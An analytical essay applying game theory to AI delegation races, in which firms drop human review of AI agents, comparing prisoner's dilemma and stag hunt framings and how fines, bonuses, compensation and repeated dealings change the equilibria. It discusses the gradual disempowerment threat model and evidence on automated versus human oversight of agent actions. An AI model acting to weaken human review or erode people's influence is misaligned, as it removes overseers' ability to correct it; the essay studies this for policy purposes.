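# From Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt in AI Delegation Races, and the Problem of Equilibrium Selection

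## What is a delegation race, and when is it a prisoner's dilemma?

A delegation race is a competition in which firms, states or individuals hand decisions to AI systems without human review because their rivals do so or might. Each competitor is a principal, the economists' term for someone who hands a task to another. A principal can either race, by letting its AI systems act without human review, or restrain, by keeping that review.

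Writers on AI policy more often discuss the development race, in which laboratories or governments compete to build more capable systems. Here, racing means advancing capabilities at full speed, and restraining means pausing or slowing down. The development and delegation races can intensify each other, but they involve different decisions. For example, a bank can delegate its lending decisions to AI without training a model.

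Researchers describe both contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually describe them as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, no matter what the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. That description fits only some delegation races, and a remedy that works in one game may do little in another.

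### Two firms and an approval step

Take two firms that sell competing accounting software. Both use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to write and change their code. Each firm has to decide whether a person must approve the agents' work before it takes effect.

Approval takes time and usually changes nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced those requests as the default on its individual and team plans with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks the ones it classes as risky. Business customers who use this mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). That figure comes from the seller, and part of the gap may exist because keen users adopted the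 mode sooner, but it gives an idea of the private gain. The accounting firm that drops approval releases its features sooner and pays for fewer hours of review, and if the rival keeps its reviewers, some of the rival's customers will switch.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to reach well beyond software. They argue that as AI systems get better at investment and supply decisions, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that cede control, possibly until they can no longer compete. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and employing one involves payroll taxes and labour law. Firms also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which makes the automation harder to avoid. States face the same pressure in defence and administration.

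The shared loss, in their account, comes from everyone doing this at once. Economies serve people tolerably well today partly because they depend on them. Wages pay for most of what consumers buy, and workers can strike or quit. Once AI systems do the work and make the decisions, people's influence weakens. In the milder version, people stay well off, but less and less of the economy responds to what they want. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer meet basic needs. Firms and institutions following their local incentives are enough to cause this, without any AI system plotting it. A country that holds back alone does not prevent it either, because the most powerful economies may then be the ones whose populations have the least say. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out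 that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues make their case without a table of payoffs, and it doesn't fully match a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players themselves end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Much of the loss in the paper falls on people in general, and in the milder version the economy booms. Two firms that had both dropped review could then both earn more than if they had kept it, so they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, even though they might be seriously harming everyone else. They would be in one only if enough of the damage fell on them, for example through an emergency ban, failures in systems that both depend on, or owners who care what happens to the society they live in.

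### The four payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff stands for everything the player cares about, so it already includes that player's own share of any common damage. With two firms in the same position and two actions, four numbers describe the whole game:

- T, for racing while the rival restrains (the "temptation")
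- R, when both restrain (the "reward")
- P, when both race (the "punishment")
- S, for restraining while the rival races (the "sucker's payoff")

The standard example sets T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, in arbitrary units. Each cell below lists firm A's payoff first.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An action is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any other action, whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own action.

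If both firms keep their reviewers, each gets 4, but either could get 5 by dropping review, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one firm drops its reviewers, the other gets 0 and could get 2 by doing the same, so this is not an equilibrium either. If both firms race by dropping their reviewers, each gets 2, and a firm that brought its reviewers back would fall to 0, so neither does. Both racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both firms would prefer the 4 they would get if both kept their reviewers.

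Racing is dominant, meaning that firm A does better by racing however confident it is that B will restrain. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, its average payoff is 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p from racing and 4p from restraining. Racing is therefore better by 2 − p, which is at least 1 because p cannot exceed 1.

Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. If T were 3 instead of 5, a firm whose rival restrains would do best to restrain as well, since 4 beats 3. A firm whose rival races would still race, since 2 beats 0. The game would then have two equilibria, one in which both firms restrain (the restraint equilibrium) and one in which both race (the racing equilibrium), and both firms would prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare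 alone. Its conditions are R > T, P > S and R > P. In a stag hunt, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is always best. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the players of a stag hunt reach, and theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

### Assumed and derived dilemmas

It is easy to write a story with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios that presents AI safety risks as games, includes one in which two AI platforms can each phase automation in with job guarantees or automate fully. A platform that automates alone wins its rival's clients, while one that phases in alone gets the worst outcome. If both automate fully, they risk unrest and emergency bans that leave them worse off than if both had phased it in. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S because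 the scenario was written that way.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, directly models the choice between delegating and checking, though the players are individual users of AI, not firms. A responsible user checks the output when the stakes call for it, while a delegative user accepts whatever looks good enough. Hila gives these choices the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, based on the free-rider problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Everyone benefits when the work in circulation is reliable, but one person's checking adds almost nothing to that reliability and takes time now. This is a reason to expect that ordering of payoffs, but Hila does not measure any of them, so the dilemma is an assumption of the model.

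Hila uses a different game for small groups. The members of a start-up all want a good product, and each must decide whether to disclose their use of AI and record where their claims come from. Hila assumes that two people get the most if both do so and less if both skip it, and that each does better by matching the other's choice, whichever it is. Hila calls this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. Unchecked delegation can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma across a whole society and a stag hunt inside a team.

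Hila also describes an outcome called delegation lock-in, in which careful users give up checking because they fall behind once the majority has stopped. When n users delegate, each of them gets

U(n) = q(n)/c + r·n

where q is the quality of the results, c is the effort they take, and r is the benefit from each further person who works the same way. (The letters for quality and effort are changed here, to keep them apart from the payoffs.) Past some level of adoption q falls, as undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs. But U keeps rising as long as r is larger than the drop in q/c that each new user causes. Delegating can therefore become more attractive while the work gets worse. Hila allows for other outcomes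 too, including one in which a stubborn minority goes on checking.

Lock-in doesn't quite fit the prisoner's dilemma, because it leads users to delegate in response to others delegating, whereas in the dilemma they would delegate whatever others did. If r is large, checking might well be the better choice while few people delegate, and the population would then have two stable states, as in a stag hunt with many players. Hila assumes that delegating is already the better choice for the earliest users. Without that assumption, the case for a prisoner's dilemma is much weaker.

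A neighbouring model derives the ordering from something more basic. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study firms that replace workers with AI, which is a different decision from dropping review. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s. It also removes an amount ℓ of consumer demand, because laid-off workers spend less, and that loss spreads evenly over all N competing firms. The firm keeps the whole saving and feels only ℓ/N of the damage. When automation has no adjustment costs, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if s lies between ℓ/N and ℓ. With two firms and ℓ = 6, and payoffs counted from zero when nobody automates, three values of s give three different games:

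| Saving s | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −3 | Neither firm automates |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 | Both automate, and both firms gain |

The arithmetic carries over to human review if unreviewed decisions do damage that spreads evenly over competitors, for instance by reducing customers' trust in the whole industry. The demand channel probably does not carry over, since reviewers are a small part of most payrolls. The model cannot produce a stag hunt, because automating changes a firm's payoff by s − ℓ/N whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, racing must give a lower payoff than restraint if the rival restrains and a higher one if the rival races. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise say that their firms cannot solve the problem by talking, because it is not a coordination failure. In Kulveit and colleagues'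 account, the gain from racing can depend on the rival. If a firm that keeps its reviewers can lose its whole market, it gains more by racing when its rival races than when its rival restrains. The same is true in the standard example, where the gain is 2 if the rival races and 1 if it restrains.

None of these losses requires an AI system to disobey. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways delegation can go wrong. In a failure of control, an agent does not do what its principal wants. In a failure of cooperation, the agents may all serve their principals faithfully and still produce a bad result together. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beachfront is worth 2 to a car alone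 and 0 to each if both take it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3, although splitting up would average 4. The paper shows that the principals' loss in a game's only equilibrium can be arbitrarily large even with perfect control. Its model assumes that every principal has already delegated everything, so it does not cover the decision to race, but the distinction helps in interpreting the payoffs. A failure of control mostly hurts the firm that delegated, and so lowers that firm's own T and P, while a failure of cooperation is more likely to hurt others as well.

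### Where the dilemma is the wrong description

If failures of control harm a firm enough, it does better to keep its reviewers whatever its rival does, and no race starts. Amazon may have experienced such failures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts reports of four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. An internal document seen by the Financial Times first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but a later version omitted this. CNBC reported that a senior executive planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in critical systems. Amazon disputes much of this, saying that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it added no new approval rules. The case shows how such harm could arise, but the facts are too contested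 to show how large it is.

Survey evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of changes to live systems rose from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August. Among respondents whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The August survey had 140 self-selected respondents, and it does not establish why they became more cautious. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, we would not expect firms to move back towards review on their own, so if the shift is real, some of them have probably found that review is in their own interest.

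Delegation could also leave everyone better off, with P above R. Racing is then dominant, but the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Whether this happens depends on how good the human review was to begin with, and Anthropic's results suggest it can be poor. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%. If human review is this weak, two firms that both drop it lose little safety and save a lot of time.

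But this compares an automated check with people clicking through prompts in someone else's test environment, and the company that ran the comparison sells the automated check. Ordinary users outside the study approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do seem to pay attention when the question matters. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A count of dangerous commands also doesn't measure the slow loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. P may well exceed R for routine edits but may not for decisions about credit or weapons, so a single firm can be in a prisoner's dilemma over some of its decisions but not others.

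In the remaining case, a firm does better by racing only if its rival races. A firm might find its reviewers worth their cost as long as its competitor bears the same cost, but unaffordable once the competitor stops. Then R exceeds T while P still exceeds S, and the firms are in a stag hunt. Some markets may already be stag hunts, and fines, audits or agreements that lower T can turn others into stag hunts.

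## Which mechanisms add a restraint equilibrium, and which leave racing in place?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) proposes to solve collective action problems in the AI development race by turning them into situations in which mutual cooperation is rational. A measure can achieve this and still leave two firms racing, because mutual racing may also remain rational. Some measures can remove the racing equilibrium if they are large enough, but others cannot at any size.

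### Two separate tests

If its rival restrains, a firm gets R by restraining and T by racing. Both restraining is therefore an equilibrium when R is at least T. If its rival races, a firm gets P by racing and S by restraining, so both racing is an equilibrium when P is at least S. The two tests have no payoff in common, which means that the result of one leaves the other open. Setting ties aside, there are four possibilities:

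| | P above S | P below S |
|---|---|---|
| **T above R** | Both race | One races, the other restrains |
| **R above T** | Two equilibria: both restrain, or both race | Both restrain |

The prisoner's dilemma is in the top left cell and the stag hunt is in the bottom left. The top right cell is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

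In the standard example T exceeds R by 1 and P exceeds S by 2. A device adds the restraint equilibrium if it makes racing worse by at least 1, relative to restraint, for a firm whose rival restrains. It removes the racing equilibrium if it does so by more than 2 for a firm whose rival races. (At exactly 1 or 2 the firm is indifferent, so the equilibrium exists but is fragile.)

The distinction goes back to Sen's (1967) *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, which is about how much a society should save. Hammond (2008) restates Sen's two games in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The assurance problem is a stag hunt in which contributing is the best choice only if everyone else contributes. In both games, it is an equilibrium for no one to contribute. Hammond says a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation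 paradox into an assurance problem. That is an improvement, but people still need enough confidence in one another to contribute.

### A fine on every firm that races

Suppose a regulator fines every firm that races by an amount f, whatever its rival does. T falls to 5 − f and P falls to 2 − f. Once f is above 1, a firm whose rival restrains does better to restrain, since 4 beats 5 − f. Once f is above 2, a firm whose rival races also does better to restrain, since 0 beats 2 − f. Between 1 and 2, both equilibria exist. With f = 1.5 the game looks like this:

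| | Firm B restrains | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3.5 |
| **Firm A races** | 3.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the firms keep racing under this fine, each gets 0.5 instead of the 2 it got before. A fine of 3 would make restraint the only equilibrium, so no firm would race and none would have to pay the fine.

These thresholds apply to the fine a firm expects, which depends on the chance of getting caught. If a regulator detects one racing firm in four, the fine has to exceed 4 to add restraint and 8 to remove racing, assuming that firms care only about their average payoff. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. If its assets are worth 6, the most it can expect to lose is 1.5, so the game remains a stag hunt even if the regulator sets a larger fine.

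Liability is the nearest real counterpart to a fine. A firm that drops review pays, on average, the damages its AI agents cause multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. But liability for negligence may not work like a flat fine, because courts often look at common industry practice when they judge whether a firm took reasonable care. If every competitor has dropped review, an injured customer may find it harder to show that any one of them was careless. Suppose liability costs a lone racer 3 but each firm only 1 when both race. T is then 2 and P is 1, so restraint and racing are both equilibria. A flat fine of 3 would have removed the racing equilibrium. Strict liability avoids this weakness because a firm pays for the harm however careful it was.

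In *From Firms to Computation* (2025), each player's penalty rises with its own count of past violations, and the count can fade over time so that a first mistake is forgivable. The paper describes the result as a coordination game. In the standard example, a fine might start at 0.5 and rise by 0.5 with each further violation. If firms think only about the current round, this fine changes nothing at first, creates a stag hunt by the third violation and removes racing at the fifth. According to the paper, AI systems that plan ahead are likely to avoid building up penalties. If the count fades too fast, the fine may never reach the level that removes racing.

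### Rewards and penalties that depend on both firms

A bonus b that each firm receives only if both restrain raises R to 4 + b, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once b is above 1. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large b is, because a firm whose rival races still gets 2 from racing and 0 from restraining. A larger bonus does reduce how confident a firm must be that its rival will restrain before restraint is worth the risk. A penalty above 1 that applies only to a lone racer also adds the restraint equilibrium, by lowering T, but racing remains an equilibrium because P and S do not change.

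*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) derives the same condition for a regulator that pays two players a bonus when both cooperate. Once the bonus exceeds T − R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In the thesis's simulations of 1,000 rounds, the regulator paid the bonus during the first 500. Total welfare rose with the size of the bonus, and cooperation emerged even at a bonus of 1, which only made the payoff from mutual cooperation equal to the temptation to defect. The regulator also taxed the players and redistributed the money, so the bonus was not the only thing helping them.

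Market access for compliant firms can be a bonus of this kind, depending on its terms. A government might buy AI-run accounting software only once all the large suppliers keep human review. A supplier that keeps its reviewers while its rival drops them then gets nothing, so racing remains an equilibrium however much the contract is worth. If the government instead admits each compliant supplier separately, a supplier that keeps human review gets the contract even if its rival doesn't. Both R and S then rise by b, and racing stops being an equilibrium once b is above 2, as with a fine.

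Hammond points out that one person in a large group hardly affects the overall rate of compliance. A reward that rises smoothly with that rate may therefore leave defection dominant. Creating an assurance problem requires a payoff that jumps when everyone complies.

### Compensation for a firm that restrains alone

Suppose instead that a firm that races alone must pay an amount k to the rival that restrained. T falls to 5 − k and S rises to k. Restraint is an equilibrium once k is above 1. Racing stops being an equilibrium once k is above 2, because a firm facing a racing rival then gets more by restraining and collecting k than by racing too. These are the same thresholds as for the fine.

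When both firms race, each pays the fine, whereas under the compensation scheme neither pays and each still gets 2. Firms might therefore accept compensation more readily, since a failed scheme leaves them no worse off than before. A fine becomes equivalent to compensation if the regulator divides the money equally between the two firms. When both race, each gets back what it paid. When only one races, it gets half of its fine back and the restrainer gets the other half. The payoffs are the same as under compensation with k = f/2, so the fine f has to exceed 2 to add a restraint equilibrium and 4 to remove the racing equilibrium.

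The two accounting firms could do the same by contract, each agreeing to indemnify the other for sales lost if it drops review while the other keeps it. They would need to establish who dropped review and how many sales the other lost as a result, which is harder for an internal approval step than for a missed delivery. They could also deposit the money with a third party in advance. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) points to similar arrangements in construction and property sales, where performance bonds and escrow accounts are standard, and to side payments in international fishing and pollution agreements.

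Transfers look less promising in the simulations in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where a planning agent tries to steer the players by changing their rewards. When the agent can only move rewards from one player to another, it helps most in chicken and least in a stag hunt. The thesis suggests that the best intervention in a stag hunt is to make joint defection worse and joint cooperation better, which pure redistribution cannot do. In the standard example, a transfer above 2 removes racing without changing the payoffs from either of those outcomes. But players who learn by experience and have already settled into joint racing may rarely reach the outcome in which anyone receives the transfer.

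### Repetition and the threat to race

Firms that interact repeatedly can punish each other without a regulator or a contract. Suppose they play the standard example over many rounds, with no fixed end. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to a payoff one round later. This weight is lower if the firm is impatient or the rivalry may end soon.

Under a trigger strategy, a firm restrains until its rival races, and from the next round on it races forever. If both firms follow this strategy, each gets 4 in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that breaks the pattern gets 5 once and 2 in every later round. Keeping to restraint is at least as good if

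4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so restraint is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Breaking the pattern in a later round does not help, because the firm faces the same comparison then.

The next table gives each firm's average payoff per round (the total multiplied by 1 − δ) when each either follows the trigger strategy or always races.

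| | Firm B: trigger | Firm B: always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: trigger** | 4, 4 | 2δ, 5 − 3δ |
| **Firm A: always races** | 5 − 3δ, 2δ | 2, 2 |

A firm that follows the trigger strategy against a constant racer gets 0 in the first round and 2 in every later round. This averages 2δ, which for every δ below 1 is less than the 2 it would get by always racing. No other strategy beats always racing, because 2 is the most a firm can get in any round against a constant racer. Always racing therefore remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. The trigger strategy works by threatening to race, and that threat cannot deter a firm whose rival is already racing.

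Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, makes the same point with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, for which the threshold chance of another round is 1/2. When the chance is 0.6, two players who follow the trigger strategy get a total of 7.5 each, and one who always defects against a trigger player gets 7. Two constant defectors get 5 each, and if only one of them switched to the trigger strategy, that player would get 4. Hobbes and Hume argued that people keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. Skyrms accepts the argument but notes that it persuades a player only if that player believes the others are persuaded too. In his view, repetition replaces the prisoner's dilemma with the cooperation problem of the stag hunt.

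The threshold of 1/3 is also close to a best case. If firms punish a breach by racing for only one round before returning to restraint, δ has to be at least 1/2. If a firm takes two rounds to notice that its rival has dropped review, the rival collects 5 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.58. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails at any δ. Nobody can punish racing in the last round, so firms will race then regardless of what happened earlier, which removes the threat in the round before, and so on back to the first. Repetition probably suits the delegation race better than the development race. A firm can bring back human review next quarter if its rival cheats, at least while it still has people able to do the work, but a laboratory that cheats once may gain a lead that can't be reversed.

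Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can make a stronger threat against a firm that abandons restraint if it would lose more than the others' restraint. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary in the development race that arranges deals between AI laboratories to share computing power and data. It charges a fee set to cover the added risk of catastrophe from the faster progress these deals allow. A laboratory that tries to bypass the intermediary risks exclusion from later deals, which is enough to deter all of them in the model. Taking part is a dominant strategy there, assuming that sharing is worth far more than the fee and that direct deals are expensive to arrange and verify. Businesses that delegate decisions to AI could similarly threaten to exclude firms that abandon restraint from a shared payment network or fraud database,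 if membership were valuable enough.

### The thresholds compared

| Device | Payoffs after the change | Restraint is an equilibrium if | Racing is an equilibrium if | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 | Never | Always | |
| Fine f on every racer | T = 5 − f, P = 2 − f | f ≥ 1 | f ≤ 2 | Liability |
| Bonus b for joint restraint | R = 4 + b | b ≥ 1 | Always | Market access once all comply |
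| Penalty b on a lone racer | T = 5 − b | b ≥ 1 | Always | Negligence judged by industry custom |
| Compensation k from a lone racer to a lone restrainer | T = 5 − k, S = k | k ≥ 1 | k ≤ 2 | Indemnity |
| Repetition with a trigger strategy | T = 5 − 3δ, S = 2δ (averages) | δ ≥ 1/3 | Always | Continuing dealings |

Only mechanisms that change P or S by enough can remove the racing equilibrium. Shared catastrophic risk can also create a stag hunt, without a regulator, because it can push T below R.

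In the standard example, a rising fine turns the game into a stag hunt before it eliminates the racing equilibrium. This happens only because T − R is smaller than P − S. The two gaps are equal in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's automation model without adjustment costs. In the earlier example with a saving of 4, both gaps are 1, so per-task fines that total more than 1 make restraint an equilibrium and eliminate the racing equilibrium at the same time. A bonus for joint restraint would still create a stag hunt there. If firms do face equal gaps, a regulator can avoid the problem of equilibrium selection by choosing the fine over the bonus.

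If T − R is the larger gap, a rising fine first turns the game into chicken instead of a stag hunt. If T is 7 in the standard example and the other payoffs are unchanged, a fine of 2.5 gives T = 4.5 and P = −0.5. Each firm still prefers to race if its rival restrains, but now prefers to restrain if its rival races. The fine has removed the joint-racing equilibrium without adding a joint-restraint one, and each firm wants the other to be the one that restrains.

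### When the firms set the payments themselves

So far the size of each payment has been taken as given. Competing firms, and especially states, may have to agree on it themselves. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) analyse games in which players can first make binding promises to pay one another, depending on what each of them does. They find that such promises do not always lead to efficient play, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

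For example, in the game with T = 7, suppose each firm promises to pay the other 3.5 if it races alone. Racing alone then brings 3.5, less than the 4 from joint restraint, and a lone restrainer gets 3.5, more than the 2 from joint racing. Restraint is therefore dominant for both. Now suppose firm A lowers its promise to 2.5. Racing alone brings A 4.5, more than the 4 from joint restraint, so A prefers to race. Firm B still restrains, because it gets 2.5 by restraining and would get only 2 by racing as well. A gains 0.5 and B loses 1.5, so their combined payoff falls from 8 to 7. Both firms have a reason to make this cut, so the efficient agreement is unstable.

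This particular move fails in the standard example. A profits from racing alone only if it promises B less than 1, which is too little to make B restrain while A races. The order in which firms make their promises can also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers allow a kind of efficiency that simultaneous offers do not.

Charness and colleagues study a simpler promise, in which each player offers to pay the other for cooperating. If two firms in the standard example offer the same amount, the payments cancel out when both restrain, and the payoffs are the same as with compensation k. But each firm has a reason to keep its offer low. Suppose each offers 3, which makes restraint dominant. If A cuts its offer to 2.5, B will still restrain, so A pays 2.5, receives 3 and ends up with 4.5. Offers above 2 are therefore unstable. That leaves offers between 1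 and 2 to support restraint, and in that range racing is also an equilibrium.

In an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, participants played one of three prisoner's dilemmas for 25 rounds. In the first game, when the players promised payments of 12 and 16, they received 44 and 48 if both cooperated and 28 and 24 if both defected. Both outcomes were equilibria. Across the three games, players cooperated 43% to 68% of the time when they could promise payments and 11% to 18% when they could not. Cooperation was most likely when both players promised the same amount.

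In the first two games, perfectly forward-looking players would never defect together, because a player who expected joint defection would gain by raising the offer until cooperation became dominant for the other. Charness and colleagues doubt that people in an experiment reason this far. The defection that remained is still weak evidence on equilibrium selection, because some pairs chose payments that did not make cooperation an equilibrium.

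The researchers also warn that firms could use the same contracts to collude. A software company could protect customers by promising to pay a rival for keeping its reviewers, but it could use the same kind of promise to keep the rival's prices high.

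## When is restraint a better bet than racing?

Under a fine of 1.2, the two accounting firms are in a stag hunt, so each firm's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep its reviewers. Game theorists call doubt about what a rival will do strategic uncertainty. This uncertainty remains even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. Only the four payoffs enter the calculation, so it applies equally to firms that delegate decisions and laboratories that compete on capabilities.

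### How sure a firm must be

Let p be the probability, in a firm's own estimate, that its rival restrains. Restraining then brings pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing brings pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice if

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

Each side is the loss from one kind of mistake, multiplied by the chance of making it. R − T is what a firm loses if it races and its rival turns out to restrain. P − S is what it loses if it restrains and its rival turns out to race. The two sides are equal at the critical belief:

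p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A firm does better to restrain only if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above p*. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) illustrates the same ratio with a stag hunt in which T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the standard example with T cut from 5 to 3. In that game, a firm loses 1 by racing when its rival restrains and 2 by restraining when its rival races, so p* is 2/3.

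In the standard example, which is a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is −1 and the formula gives p* = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so restraint is not worthwhile however confident one side is that the other will also show restraint. The formula applies only to a stag hunt, where both losses are positive.

A fine f on every racing firm makes the two losses f − 1 and 2 − f, which add up to 1, so p* = 2 − f. With a fine of 1.2, restraint is the better bet only if a firm is more than 80% sure that its rival will restrain. At exactly 80%, restraining brings 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and racing brings 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 3.2. This fine makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but a firm that is 75% sure its rival will restrain still does better to race. Compensation k from a lone racer to a lone restrainer gives the same result, p* = 2 − k.

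A bonus b for joint restraint lowers p* more gradually. It raises the loss from a needless race to b − 1 but leaves the loss from lone restraint at 2, so p* = 2/(1 + b). The firm needs 80% confidence with a bonus of 1.5 and still needs 20% with a bonus of 9, and p* never reaches zero however large the bonus.

If a racing rival does an extra 10 of damage to the other firm, whatever that firm does, joint racing becomes a disaster, but p* stays the same because P and S fall by the same amount. Warnings about how badly a race will end should therefore change a firm's choice only if its own restraint would prevent some of the harm. If the damage falls only on a firm that restrains alone, p* rises. With the fine at 1.2 and S at −2 instead of 0, a firm has to be 93% sure that its rival will restrain. This case may be more common in the development race, where a laboratory that pauses alone could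 fall behind for good.

### Even odds

If a firm has no idea what its rival will do and treats both actions as equally likely, it should restrain when p* is below 1/2, or equivalently when R + S > T + P. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), call the equilibrium that this comparison favours risk dominant. Restraint becomes risk dominant when the fine rises above 1.5 or the bonus above 3.

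| Device | Restraint becomes an equilibrium at | Restraint becomes risk dominant above | Racing stops being an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on every racer | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Compensation to a lone restrainer | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bonus for joint restraint | 1 | 3 | Never |
| Penalty on a lone racer | 1 | 3 | Never |
| Repetition with a trigger strategy | δ = 1/3 | δ = 0.6 | Never |

These are expected fines, so if a regulator catches one racing firm in four, the fine has to exceed 6 for restraint to be risk dominant. Liability for negligence looks better by this test. In the earlier example, with T = 2 and P = 1, p* is only 1/3, so a firm with no information about its rival should choose restraint.

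Rivals are often unequal. Van Damme gives a version of the test for this case, in which restraint is risk dominant if the two players' critical beliefs add up to less than 1. Suppose racing would cost firm A an expected 1.2 in fines but would cost firm B 1.9, perhaps because B is easier to inspect. A has to be 80% sure that B will show restraint, while B has to be only 10% sure of A. The sum is 0.9, so restraint is risk dominant despite A's high threshold.

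Harsanyi and Selten justify the even-odds test with a longer argument. Each firm supposes that its rival has some degree of confidence that it will restrain, and treats every level from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The rival restrains if its confidence is above p*, which has a probability of 1 − p*. Under the fine of 1.2 this is 20%, far short of the 80% that would justify restraint. Both firms therefore plan to race, and each has even more reason to race once it takes the other's plan into account. If p* were below 1/2, the same steps would lead both firms to restrain.

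Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object to assigning even odds to the choice of a rival who is also reasoning. If the argument from even odds were sound, the rival could follow it too and would choose one action for certain, which contradicts the argument's starting assumption. Under the fine of 1.2, two firms that both assume even odds will both race, so each was wrong to give its rival a 50% chance of restraining.

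This is a good objection to treating even odds as a rational belief, but a weaker one to using risk dominance as a measure of how much doubt an equilibrium can withstand. Under this fine, two firms that expect restraint will abandon it once each thinks the other more than 20% likely to race, while two firms that expect racing will keep racing until each thinks the other more than 80% likely to restrain.

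### The price of being cheated once

For firms that interact repeatedly, the choice is between the trigger strategy and always racing. In average payoffs per round, at a discount factor of δ, a needless race costs 3δ − 1 and misplaced trust costs 2 − 2δ, so

p* = 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

At δ = 1/3, where restraint first becomes an equilibrium, p* is 1, so a firm would have to be certain that its rival was following the trigger strategy. Restraint becomes risk dominant only above δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.9, a firm needs to be only about 11% sure, because it expects so many more rounds that being cheated in the first one hardly matters.

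The usual threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), omits S, the payoff to a player who cooperates and is cheated. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo criticise standard models of collusion and long-term contracts for this omission. S has no effect on whether cooperation is an equilibrium, but it should affect whether players risk cooperating. They find that every cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominated over a substantial range of payoffs and discount factors, so using a more sophisticated strategy than the trigger would not help in that range.

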